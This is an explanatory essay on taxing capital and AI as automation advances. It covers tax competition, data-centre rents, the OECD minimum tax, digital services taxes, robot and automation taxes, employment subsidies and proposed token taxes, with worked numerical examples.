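A government that taxes capital more heavily than other countries do gives owners a reason to invest elsewhere. Suppose the automated island and a much larger neighbour both tax owners at 12.5%, and a machine that costs 100 coins earns 8 coins a year in either place, of which owners keep 7. The island then raises its rate to 29% to compensate its workers. Owners now keep 5.7 coins on the island and 7 next door, so they build their new machines next door and ship some old ones there. They stop only when machines on the island are scarce enough to earn almost 10 coins a year each, which again leaves 7 after tax.

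The neighbour gains machines, tax revenue and better-equipped workers, so it has little reason to raise its own rate. Other countries may cut their rates to attract machines, which economists call tax competition.

Albrecht's warning that workers would end up paying a capital tax depended on savers refusing to accept a lower return. In a small country acting alone, workers would end up paying even if savers would accept less, because savers can still earn the old return abroad. Under the same simple assumptions, the country's revenue from owners is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(α/(1 − α)), where τ is the tax rate and α the capital share. Revenue peaks at τ = 1 − α, which is the labour share, so the rate that raises the most money is 60% before automation and 20% afterwards. At 20%, the automated island would eventually collect about 168 coins from owners, compared with 150 at the old rate, and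 wages would fall from 300 coins to 210. Compensating its workers in full required 350 coins from owners. The real limit would be higher, because these assumptions leave out rents and treat moving capital as free.

### Why automation could make capital more mobile

People care much more about where they live than about where their machines are. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income less than wages. They expect full automation to widen the difference, partly because capital that grows quickly also relocates quickly.

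Suppose an investor owns machines worth 100 coins in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. The table shows how long it takes for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. The return is what the machines earn minus their loss of value.

| Yearly return | Machines keep their value | Machines lose 30% of their value a year |
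|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 1 year |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

Trammell and Patel compare the two returns for machines that keep their value, but wear matters just as much. If the investor starts with 100 coins in each country and earns a 5% return, they have 210 coins after a year. If the machines in the high-tax country have lost 30% of their value and the investor hasn't replaced them, 70 of those coins are there and 140 are in the other country. Albrecht considered a 30% loss plausible for AI hardware, so data centres could relocate this fast without explosive growth.

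Factories today also need workers nearby, often with particular skills. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, including places where hardly anyone lives, until natural resources ran short.

Finally, Trammell and Patel suggest that some capital could operate in international waters or outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. But ships sail under a national flag, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps a satellite under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it. Owners would be more likely to register their machines wherever taxes were lowest, as shipowners already do.

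### What ties a data centre down

Data centre owners cannot simply pick the country with the lowest tax. A data centre needs land, permits, chips and a grid connection, which can take years to get. US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to some countries since 2022. A company also would not want to keep a valuable model where the government might seize it or fail to protect it from thieves.

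A country can tax the advantages it offers. If a data centre earns €20 million more a year beside a dam that supplies cheap electricity than it could anywhere else, the government can take most of that €20 million without giving the owner a reason to leave. This extra income is an economic rent, like the income from farmland. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers.

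The buildings and power lines also last much longer than the chips. Once an owner has paid for them, a government could raise taxes substantially without driving the owner out. But investors know this, and may refuse to build in a country that has done it before. Secure, well-connected countries therefore have some room to tax AI capital, but probably less than one would expect from the cost of moving an existing data centre.

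### How strongly companies respond today

Companies can respond to a tax by moving real investment or by moving only the profits they report. For example, a Spanish subsidiary that sells €100 million of AI services could pay a sister company in Bermuda €90 million to use the model. Most of the profit would then appear in Bermuda, even if all the customers and computers were in Spain. Tax authorities try to police the prices that parts of a company charge each other, known as transfer prices, but there may be no outside sale of the same model on the same terms to compare them with.

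Feld and Heckemeyer's *FDI and Taxation* (2011) collected about 700 estimates of how foreign investment responds to tax. The median estimate was that raising the tax rate by one percentage point reduces foreign investment by about 2.5%. Heckemeyer and Overesch (2017) reviewed 27 studies of reported profits and found that the same increase reduces them by about 0.8%.

These responses are large, but a tax increase can still raise revenue. If a country raises its rate from 25% to 26% and reported profits fall by 0.8%, revenue rises by 3.2% instead of 4%. Even if total taxable profit fell by 2.5%, revenue would still rise by 1.4%. Milin argues in *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* that the United States taxes corporations less than similar countries do and could tax them more without becoming less competitive. That is plausible for a country with a huge market and most of the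 leading AI companies. But all the estimates come from economies in which firms need workers, so they probably understate how mobile capital would be after automation.

### A minimum rate of 15%

Governments can limit tax competition by agreeing on a minimum rate. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, more than 135 countries joined an agreement in 2021, negotiated through the OECD, under which multinationals with revenue above €750 million pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

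More than 65 countries had begun to implement the deal by October 2025, according to the news agency AAP. Tax havens have benefited from it so far. Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, because a haven that taxes profits at 15% now collects money that other governments could otherwise collect. Speck asks whether countries will go back to competing for companies in other ways, such as tax incentives.

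The rules also exempt some profit from real activity in each country. The exemption will eventually equal 5% of a company's payroll there plus 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment. A data centre worth €10 billion that earned €1 billion a year would then owe the 15% minimum on only half its profit. Its tax would be €75 million, or 7.5% of its total profit. If it earned €10 billion, it would owe over 14% of its profit. The minimum therefore falls mainly on returns above 5%, which makes it partly a tax on rents.

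The United States withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-up to American companies. Under a compromise reached in January 2026, groups with a US parent are exempt from top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders, on the grounds that US law already taxes those profits adequately (law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026, and only the United States qualified when the deal was announced (accounting firm RSM). In return, other countries secured a renewed commitment that domestic top-up taxes take priority, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*.

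Milin told the International Bar Association that the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. Ireland can still collect 15% from an American AI company's Irish profits. But if the company moves its profits to a country without a top-up tax, France can no longer collect the difference between the tax paid there and 15%.

Even a complete minimum tax would leave plenty of tax competition. If every other country charged 15%, owners on the island with a 29% tax could still cut their rate by 14 percentage points by leaving.

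### Taxing companies where their customers are

A company can move its computers and profits more easily than its customers. Digital services taxes therefore charge large technology companies a percentage of their revenue from users in a country. At a rate of 3%, a company with €1 billion of such revenue pays €30 million, wherever its servers are.

Because the tax ignores costs, it takes a much larger share of profit from some companies than from others. The €30 million is 5% of profit for a company that keeps 60% of its revenue as profit, but 30% for one that keeps 10%. An AI company would have to pay even if it were still losing money. Most existing taxes of this kind target services such as online advertising and marketplaces, so governments might have to widen them to cover AI subscriptions.

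Who would bear the tax depends on what it costs to serve another customer. If it costs almost nothing, a tax on revenue works like a tax on profit, and a monopoly has no reason to raise its price, just as the island's ferry company had none. Running AI models takes expensive chips and electricity, so customers would probably pay part of the tax.

More than a dozen countries, including France, Italy, Austria and the United Kingdom, have imposed digital services taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Poland and Belgium are preparing their own, while Canada and Turkey have given way to American pressure, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026).

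In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He might not be able to impose it at once, because the Supreme Court struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. But a government that expects to raise a few hundred million euros from such a tax may not want to risk its exports.

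The European Union could resist such threats better than any one member. António Costa, who chairs its leaders' summits, has proposed a 3% digital services tax to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*). It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*). After a summit in late November, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*).

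But every member state has to agree. On 2 December, Ireland vowed to oppose the tax, and its minister for European affairs said that damaging businesses' ability to compete and employ people would be "self-defeating", according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). Ireland hosts many American technology companies, so it has more to lose than most members. Tax competition among member states may therefore block the tax, which was meant to overcome tax competition outside the EU.

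Economists have designed a broader alternative, the destination-based cash-flow tax. A company pays tax on its sales to customers in a country, minus what it spends there on wages, supplies and equipment. The tax applies to imports but not exports, so a company that moves its data centre abroad still owes tax on its sales at home. Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed a 20% version in 2016 and dropped it in 2017.

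A VAT has the same base, except that companies cannot deduct wages, so the two taxes become almost identical when companies pay hardly any wages. Automation would therefore turn the VAT that most countries already have into something close to the tax on mobile companies that economists wanted. But like any consumption tax, it would not tax owners who reinvested their money or spent it abroad.

### Countries with displaced workers and no AI companies

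Taxes based on where customers are do little for countries that relied on selling labour to foreign customers. Suppose a country's call centre workers earn $1 billion a year, and the government collects $200 million of it in tax. An American AI company then offers the same service for $200 million. If the call centres served local firms, the government could charge a 15% tax on the AI service and collect $30 million, plus some tax when the firms' owners spent what they had saved. If the call centres served American firms, the buyer and seller would now both be in the United States, so the country would lose $1 billion in wages and have no sale to tax.

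Korinek and Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from trade. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to end once machines replace workers. Countries' relative incomes would then roughly reflect how much capital per person each started with.

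Importing the machines would not solve the problem if foreigners owned them. Growiec and colleagues model a country behind the technological frontier in which some of the income from capital and AI goes abroad. They point out that inequality among the country's people is the same whether this income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

Such a country could still tax its residents' spending, its land and any data centres built there for its electricity. It could also tax payments to foreign AI companies, though tax treaties often limit this. Minerals would help a few countries a great deal. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. These taxes would probably not replace the revenue most countries get from taxing work, so those countries would also need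 a share of profits made elsewhere.

The most detailed plan for sharing profits was another part of the OECD agreement. It would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of a company's profit above a 10% margin, if the company had more than €20 billion in revenue. Suppose an AI company makes €40 billion on revenue of €100 billion. Its profit above the margin is €30 billion, so customers' countries could tax €7.5 billion. A country with 1% of the sales could tax €75 million, which would bring in about €19 million at a rate of 25%. The plan never took effect. Member countries have since asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

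Even this formula would allocate revenue according to sales, so a poor country with few customers would receive little. Sharing revenue by population would help such a country much more, but rich countries would have to agree to give money away. The International Monetary Fund's *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024) supports stronger taxes on capital income, but a country can collect them only if it can reach the capital or its owners.

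Many developing countries want to move negotiations to the United Nations, where they have more votes. Negotiators there have drafted a tax convention and a separate agreement on services sold across borders, with a deadline in about the second half of 2027, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, complains that the convention still lacks provisions for taxing multinationals fairly, and that the agreement on services relies too much on existing treaties and transfer pricing. Talks in August did not resolve the main dispute over which countries may tax what, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026).

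When negotiators met again in Nairobi in December, India proposed that harmful tax practices should include those that "erode the tax base of another jurisdiction", and countries from several regions supported it. But the draft does not require anyone to stop such practices, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a page that the campaign group Tax Justice Network updates during the talks. The United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, walked out of the negotiations in February 2025.

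An agreement could also become harder to enforce as automation advances. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few workers, so other countries can easily punish them. Trammell and Patel warn that a country which attracted most of the world's self-reproducing capital might outgrow all other countries combined and threaten any that tried to sanction it. They hope that AI will make it easier to monitor agreements and make threats of punishment credible, but they call this hope "tenuous". Countries without AI companies have more leverage now, while those companies still want their customers and minerals. If people in these countries lose their wages, AI companies will lose much less by being shut out of their markets.

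## Can taxes on automation or subsidies for work keep people employed?

The taxes discussed so far would mostly collect money from the owners of machines after the machines had taken over the work. Governments could also try to keep people in jobs by making automation more expensive or workers cheaper to employ. US taxes currently favor automation over employing people.

### How taxes tip the choice

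An effective tax rate is the share of an investment's return that goes to tax after deductions. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the rate on equipment and software, the kinds of capital that firms use to automate, fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 tax reform. They estimate the rate on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% when it includes the benefits people lose as they earn more.

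About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from more generous rules on depreciation. A firm that buys a $100,000 machine can deduct the price from its taxable profits, traditionally a little each year as the machine wears out. Over time, US law has let firms deduct more of the price at once, which is worth more because the tax saving comes sooner. The 2017 reform let them deduct all of it in the first year. This allowance began to shrink in 2023, but a 2025 law restored it permanently.

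Under the new law, corporations pay an effective rate of 3.3% on equipment, down from 10.8%, and 1.8% on software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). These figures and the earlier 5% come from different methods, so they are not strictly comparable, but all are far below the tax rate on labour.

Suppose a worker needs to take home $40,000 a year. A machine that can do the same job costs $168,000 and loses 20% of its value each year, and investors require a 5% return after tax. Without taxes, the lost value and the return add up to 25% of the machine's price, or $42,000 a year, so the worker is slightly cheaper. The table adds a 25.5% tax on labour and a 3.3% tax on the machine's return.

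| Yearly cost to the employer | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| Tax | $13,700 | $300 |
| After tax | $53,700 | $42,300 |

The firm saves $11,400 a year by installing a machine that, before tax, costs more than the worker. To cost the firm no more than the machine, the worker would have to accept take-home pay of about $31,500.

Equal tax rates would not close this gap. At a rate of 25.5%, the machine would still cost only about $44,900 a year, because the tax falls on its 5% return while the labour tax falls on the whole wage. Replacing the wage tax with a consumption tax would not close it either. The worker would need higher pay to buy the same goods, while the firm could claim back the tax on the machine. Moving from wage taxes to consumption taxes would therefore protect government revenue without removing the incentive to automate.

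### Do firms automate too much?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also calculated what the tax rates should be. In their model, a government has to raise a fixed amount from labour and capital, and it should put a lower tax on whichever shrinks more in response. The best rates satisfy:

Capital: τ/(1 − τ) = M/ε_K

Labour: τ/(1 − τ) = M/ε_L − (1 − M)f

Here ε_K and ε_L measure how strongly the supplies of capital and labour respond to tax, and M rises with the government's need for revenue. The last term, f, reflects how people who lose a job often can't find another that pays as well. This means employment is already too low, which is a reason to tax labour less. The paper sets ε_K at 0.65, ε_L at 0.7 and f at 0.15. With M at about 0.236, the formulas give a tax of roughly 27% on capital and 18% on labour.

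Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would raise employment by 4% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. If the government could not change either rate, the best policy in the model would be a separate automation tax of about 10% on machines used for tasks that people do comparatively well. Firms would then automate such a task only if doing so cut their costs by more than 10%, and employment would rise by 1.1%. The firm in the example would still install its machine, which cuts costs by 21%.

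An automation tax can help because some automation achieves very little. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation". If a machine costs a firm $53,600 a year and a worker costs $53,700, the firm gains $100 a year by automating, but the government loses $13,700 a year in tax if the worker doesn't find another job.

A higher tax on all machines would target automation less precisely. If conveyor belts become more expensive, a warehouse that already uses them will move fewer boxes and need fewer packers, rather than hire people to carry boxes. One version of the model therefore combines a 13% automation tax with a slightly lower general tax on capital.

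The think tank ITIF (2020) objected to a related report from MIT, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Some of the evidence that Acemoglu and colleagues cite supports the critics. In one study, US counties more exposed to the faster depreciation rules had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment than less exposed counties, with no change in wages. Cheaper machines apparently brought jobs there, though some of the jobs may have come from elsewhere.

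The recommended tax on capital also depends on setting ε_K, the elasticity of capital supply, at 0.65, which is in line with studies of wealth taxes in small European economies. If savers insisted on a fixed after-tax return, as in Albrecht's argument about who bears capital taxes, ε_K would be infinite and the best tax on capital would be zero. The case for cutting taxes on labour is stronger than the case for taxing machines.

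### The principle of production efficiency

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees argued that taxes should generally not distort which inputs firms use to produce, a principle called production efficiency. Suppose a robot can do for $100 what would take $110 of labour. A robot tax that makes the firm choose labour wastes $10. The government could instead let the firm use the robot, tax people's incomes or spending to compensate the worker, and still have money left over. For similar reasons, Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing robots or computing power while people still account for most consumption.

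Acemoglu and colleagues agree that an automation tax would do no good if labour and capital taxes were already at the right rates. Other economists have found a reason to tax robots even when the government sets its income tax as well as it can. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that a government could set a separate tax for every kind of labour, but real governments usually charge two people with the same income the same tax, whatever their occupations.

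Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $80. The government wants to support clerks, who earn $800 in a 40-hour week. But an engineer could also earn $800 by working only ten hours, and collect the same support. More generous support makes this more tempting. Suppose a robot tax then raises the clerk's wage to $22 and lowers the engineer's to $77. The engineer would have to work more than 11 hours to match a clerk's weekly income of $880, so the government can give clerks a little more support without making it more tempting for engineers to cut their hours. The government has to weigh this benefit against the output lost by using fewer robots.

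### How high should a robot tax be?

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) find in *Should Robots be Taxed?* that the benefit of taxing robots lasts only a few decades. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. People choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. The best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It falls to zero once the routine workers who chose their jobs before the policy began have retired.

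Younger people can still avoid routine work, so the government offers future routine workers less support to encourage them to learn other skills. This creates a commitment problem. In thirty years, a new group of routine workers will be unable to retrain, and the government will be tempted to tax robots again to help them. If young people expect this, fewer of them will avoid routine jobs. The model also assumes that young people will always have other jobs to train for, which might not be true with transformative AI.

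Bill Gates has proposed a robot tax for a different reason, to replace the income tax that displaced workers used to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues reject this argument because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. But a government can collect more money and still not have enough, as in Bastani and colleagues' forecasts for Europe.

Thuemmel (2018), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, adds a group of workers who are paid less than routine workers and whose work robots don't replace, such as cleaners. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and professionals, but widens the gap between routine workers and cleaners. In theory, the government might do better to subsidise robots. For the United States, Thuemmel finds a best tax of 1.8% if people cannot change occupation. If they can, the best tax falls to 0.86%, because some people move into the routine jobs that the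 tax has made better paid. The welfare gain is worth about $21 per person per year if people cannot change occupation and $9 if they can.

In this model, inequality rises as robots get cheaper, but both the best tax on robots and the benefit from it eventually fall to almost nothing. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar result in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They say that once an economy has many robots, each additional one may have less effect on wages, so taxing it does less to reduce inequality.

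Costinot and Werning start from estimates of how robots have changed wages at different income levels, rather than from detailed assumptions about how robots and workers produce things. They then ask how much a robot tax would add to what income taxes already do. They find that the tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning says that people who want a steep robot tax are right to want a tax, but that the rate should be lower.

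These low rates depend on evidence about industrial robots. Thuemmel, like Costinot and Werning, used a study of US robots between 1990 and 2007, which found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. AI could affect many more occupations, and a larger effect on relative wages could justify a larger tax.

### When would it make sense to tax AI?

Industrial robots mostly replaced routine workers, whereas AI may replace well-paid professionals. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with cognitive and manual workers. It assumes that AI lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, while traditional machinery does the reverse.

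Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour and a plumber earns $30. The government wants to support plumbers, but programmers could claim the support by working fewer hours. AI narrows the pay gap and gives programmers less reason to do this, so the government should subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. If AI then cuts the programmer's wage to $25 while the plumber's rises to $40, the government will want to support programmers instead. More AI would now widen the gap, so the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machinery.

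Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, but workers in their model cannot switch. The policy instead reverses when manual workers, rather than cognitive workers, would gain by earning less to claim support meant for the other group. A government that waited for cognitive workers to move into manual jobs might therefore act too early or too late. The result also requires manual work to remain hard to automate. If robots could do that work too, protecting one group's wages against the other's would achieve little.

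Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, would leave AI untaxed when its producers compete, and tax the workers who gain from it. In their model, AI companies need skilled engineers to build AI, so engineers' pay rises faster than GDP as AI improves. Pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, because they have to compete with its price. If the government taxes the engineers and subsidises the displaced workers, everyone can end up better off than before AI.

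The right tax rate on engineers depends on the government's goal. If it only wants displaced workers to consume as much as they did before AI, the rate rises at first, then falls as that fixed amount becomes a smaller share of a growing economy. If it wants them to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising. When a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to pay for the compensation, but they eventually become large enough.

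Jackson and Kanik can leave AI untaxed because they assume that people work the same amount whatever their tax rate, and that the government can tax each kind of worker separately. Under these assumptions, an engineer can't cut his hours to ten and claim the support meant for clerks. They also assume that AI companies will keep needing engineers. If AI could build its own successors, the government would have no highly paid AI engineers to tax.

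Another argument for taxing automation is that layoffs reduce consumer demand. A firm that lays off workers saves their wages, but other firms lose some of those workers' spending. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that a tax is justified because firms ignore the harm they do to one another's sales. *Don’t tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times column, calls this kind of reasoning "as simple as it is wrong". Total demand need not fall if owners spend the extra profit or invest it in new factories.

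If *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) is right, whether a tax saves jobs depends on what is taxed. Suppose automating a job raises a firm's profit from $100 to $110. A 50% tax on profit leaves the firm with $50 if it keeps the worker and $55 if it automates, so it still automates. Paying everyone a basic income doesn't change the firm's decision either. A fixed charge of $12 for each automated job does, because the firm is left with $98 if it automates and $100 if it keeps the worker. Taxes on AI profits could therefore pay for large transfers without saving any jobs.

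### South Korea's "robot tax"

In 2017, the South Korean government announced a cut in a subsidy for automation. The headline of Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt ‘robot tax’* presented the cut as a new kind of tax. The subsidy was a tax credit that let firms subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills. According to The Korea Times, the government cut the credit from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, while small firms kept 7%. ITIF (2026) instead reports a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms.

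Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation investment fell sharply in industries with many affected firms. ITIF estimates that robot installations fell by an average of 28% compared with the same industries in Japan. This response is surprisingly strong, since the change added only $2,000 to $4,000 to the cost of a $100,000 robot. Some firms may have bought robots early to get the old credit, which would exaggerate the fall.

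The effect on jobs is less clear. Holtmann and colleagues found that affected firms increased employment, but ITIF describes the average effect as statistically insignificant. Both report that firms with easy access to finance bought fewer robots and hired more people. Firms short of money cut their investment overall. Holtmann and colleagues also found that the firms with easy access to finance invested more productively afterwards, which suggests that the tax credit had subsidized some wasteful automation. South Korea's experience is therefore better evidence for ending subsidies to automation than for taxing it.

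The government also gives tax credits to firms that hire people. A 2025 reform extended these credits through 2028 and made them larger for employers who keep workers longer, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

### Paying employers to keep people

Governments can make workers cheaper to employ by cutting payroll taxes or by paying part of their wages. Neither policy requires officials to decide what counts as a robot. In the earlier example, the firm would keep its worker if the effective tax on labour fell from 25.5% to about 5%. Abolishing the US payroll tax, which is 15.3% for most workers, would not be quite enough, because the worker would still cost about $44,500 a year, compared with $42,300 for the machine. The federal government would also lose about 36% of its revenue.

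A tax cut limited to low earners would cost less. Bastani and colleagues cite work by Kleven and Zidar, who find that automation calls for labour taxes that rise more steeply with income. But even a well-designed subsidy usually goes to many people who would have kept their jobs anyway. If a government pays $10,000 for each of 100 workers and five of them would otherwise have lost their jobs, it spends $200,000 for each job it saves.

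The subsidy also has to grow as machines improve. The table shows how much the government would have to pay to keep the same worker employed at $40,000 a year, with no tax on the wage.

| Yearly cost of the machine | Employer pays the worker | Government pays the worker |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $36,000 |

In the last row, someone who works 2,000 hours a year produces only as much as a $4,000 machine, or $2 an hour. The government could give this person the same $36,000 without requiring work. The person would have $4,000 less but 2,000 more free hours, and most people would probably prefer that.

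Some people would miss their jobs for reasons other than money. This alone does not justify making support conditional on work, because people who enjoy a job can choose to do it for low pay. Korinek and Lockwood report a result by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs that requiring work is desirable only if work benefits people in ways they fail to take into account when deciding whether to work. For example, someone might underestimate how lonely they would be without colleagues.

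Effects on other people could also justify a subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that unemployment can harm families and communities and affect political behaviour, but they leave these harms out of their estimates because they are hard to measure. If the harms are large, subsidising jobs could make sense long after the work itself had lost most of its value. A government would first have to ask whether people needed a job or just social contact and something to do.

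A job guarantee goes further, because the government offers a job at a set wage to anyone who wants one. The government can choose work that people prefer humans to do, such as visiting the elderly. The guarantee can also raise pay in private jobs. If a private employer offers $30,000 and the guaranteed job pays $40,000, the employer has to raise its offer or lose the worker. But if the employer can buy a machine to do the job for $20,000, it will let the worker go.

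### Steering innovation

Governments could also influence which machines companies invent. A diagnostic tool that lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work can raise the nurse's pay, unlike a robot that replaces the nurse. Korinek and Lockwood list this approach among the policies for the period before labour loses its importance, citing work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on directing innovation towards technologies that make workers more productive.

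Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason to do this even if taxes on labour and capital are already right. Research into automation uses money and talent that could have gone into inventions more useful to workers. They note that new technology in the four decades after the Second World War involved less automation and created more new tasks for people than it has since.

The US government already heavily subsidizes research. The effective tax rate on corporate research and development is about −47%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025). An investor who requires a 5% return after tax can therefore accept a project that earns 3.4% before tax. Much of this support comes from a tax credit that doesn't depend on whether the research helps workers or replaces them. The government could give more of this support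 to projects that help workers.

Bastani and colleagues find that if governments expand public services to meet demand, tools that make workers more productive worsen deficits when they help private firms most, but improve public finances when they help public-service workers most. Better tools for teachers and nurses could therefore protect jobs and save money.

Steering AI toward helping workers rather than replacing them is difficult because one system can do both. A coding assistant may make programmers more productive this year and replace them next year, with few changes to the product. Officials could more easily steer the design of a surgical instrument than that of a general-purpose AI model. Steering could still delay job losses, but it becomes less useful as AI learns to operate tools designed for workers as well as people can.

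### What can a subsidised worker withhold?

Keeping people employed might also preserve their bargaining power, but this depends on what happens when they refuse to work. A worker might receive $4,000 from an employer and $36,000 from the government. If the worker quits, the employer loses nothing, because a $4,000 machine can do the same work. The government saves $36,000, unless it has to support the worker in some other way.

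An automation tax gives workers a little more leverage over employers. If the tax raises a machine's cost from $4,000 to $45,000, an employer would rather pay a worker $44,000 than automate, so the worker can bargain for more than the work would otherwise be worth. But this leverage comes entirely from the tax, so employers have a strong reason to lobby for its repeal, and workers can defend the tax better by voting than by striking.

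Both policies give workers some short-term leverage, because firms that employ people may not have the machines ready to replace them. If everyone in a warehouse walks out, the owner loses money until robots arrive, which could take months. A walkout in an office would do little harm if software could take over the work in an afternoon. Subsidised jobs could therefore give workers more leverage in physical work than in office work, at least until employers kept spare robots.

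Workers would have even less leverage over the government, since they would receive more from it than they paid in tax. Their jobs could also make them more dependent on officials, as public jobs do in oil states. A manager who records attendance at guaranteed work could punish people for joining a protest by marking them absent. But people who meet at work every day can organise more easily than people who stay at home. Unions, clubs or churches could also provide this political benefit, without a subsidised job.

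A law that reserved jobs such as soldier, police officer, judge and power-grid engineer for people could preserve more leverage than millions of subsidised jobs. But a small group would hold that leverage, and everyone else would have to rely on its members to refuse orders that should be refused.

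## How would a tax on AI be levied in practice?

A tax on AI has to apply to something officials can measure. AI companies often bill customers by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, so a government could tax tokens. It could also tax AI companies' revenue or profits, the chips and electricity they use, or employers who replace workers with AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for Vanderbilt University, lists all of these options.

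| Tax on | Who hands over the money | Ways to avoid it | What it falls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI companies | Buy from abroad, or run a free model | Consumers, and firms' inputs unless firms are exempt |
| AI revenue | AI companies | Bundle AI with other products | The same as a token tax |
| Chips | Importers or data centre owners | Install the chips abroad | Firms' inputs |
| Data centre electricity | Data centre operators | Build somewhere else | Firms' inputs |
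| Excess profits | AI companies and chipmakers | Report the profits in a tax haven | Economic rents |
| Layoffs | Employers | Stop hiring, or use contractors | The decision to replace workers |

### A family and a law firm

Korinek and Lockwood sort AI taxes by the ordinary taxes they resemble. Taxes on owning computing hardware or robots are capital taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save these taxes for a later stage, when AI systems use resources for their own purposes. Taxes on tokens or digital services work as consumption taxes only if they exempt businesses.

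Suppose a government taxes tokens at 10%. A family that buys $100 worth of AI tutoring now pays $110, just as it would under a 10% VAT. A law firm that needs a contract checked could use an AI model for $100 or a paralegal for $105. With the tax, the model costs $110, so the firm uses the paralegal. The government collects no token tax, and the work costs $5 more than it would have without the tax. If the firm could claim the $10 back, as it could under a VAT, it would use the model. The government would still collect tax when the firm's services, or the products they helped to make, were sold to consumers.

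But some politicians want the firm to keep the paralegal. A government that hopes to slow automation has to tax business use and accept some waste. If it exempts businesses, its token tax may raise money but will save almost no jobs. Korinek and Lockwood add that taxing business use could steer innovation towards tools that help workers.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed US proposal, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax business use. Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced it in August 2026. Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026)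 reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The tax would exclude some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation.

Although people call this a token tax, most companies would probably pay it on their revenue. A company that sells $10 billion worth of tokens at the market price would owe $200 million under the token calculation and $300 million under the revenue calculation, and would pay the larger amount. The token amount is higher only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, which could happen if it gave a chatbot away and earned its money from something else. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar says he included both amounts so that companies could not escape the tax by redefining a token.

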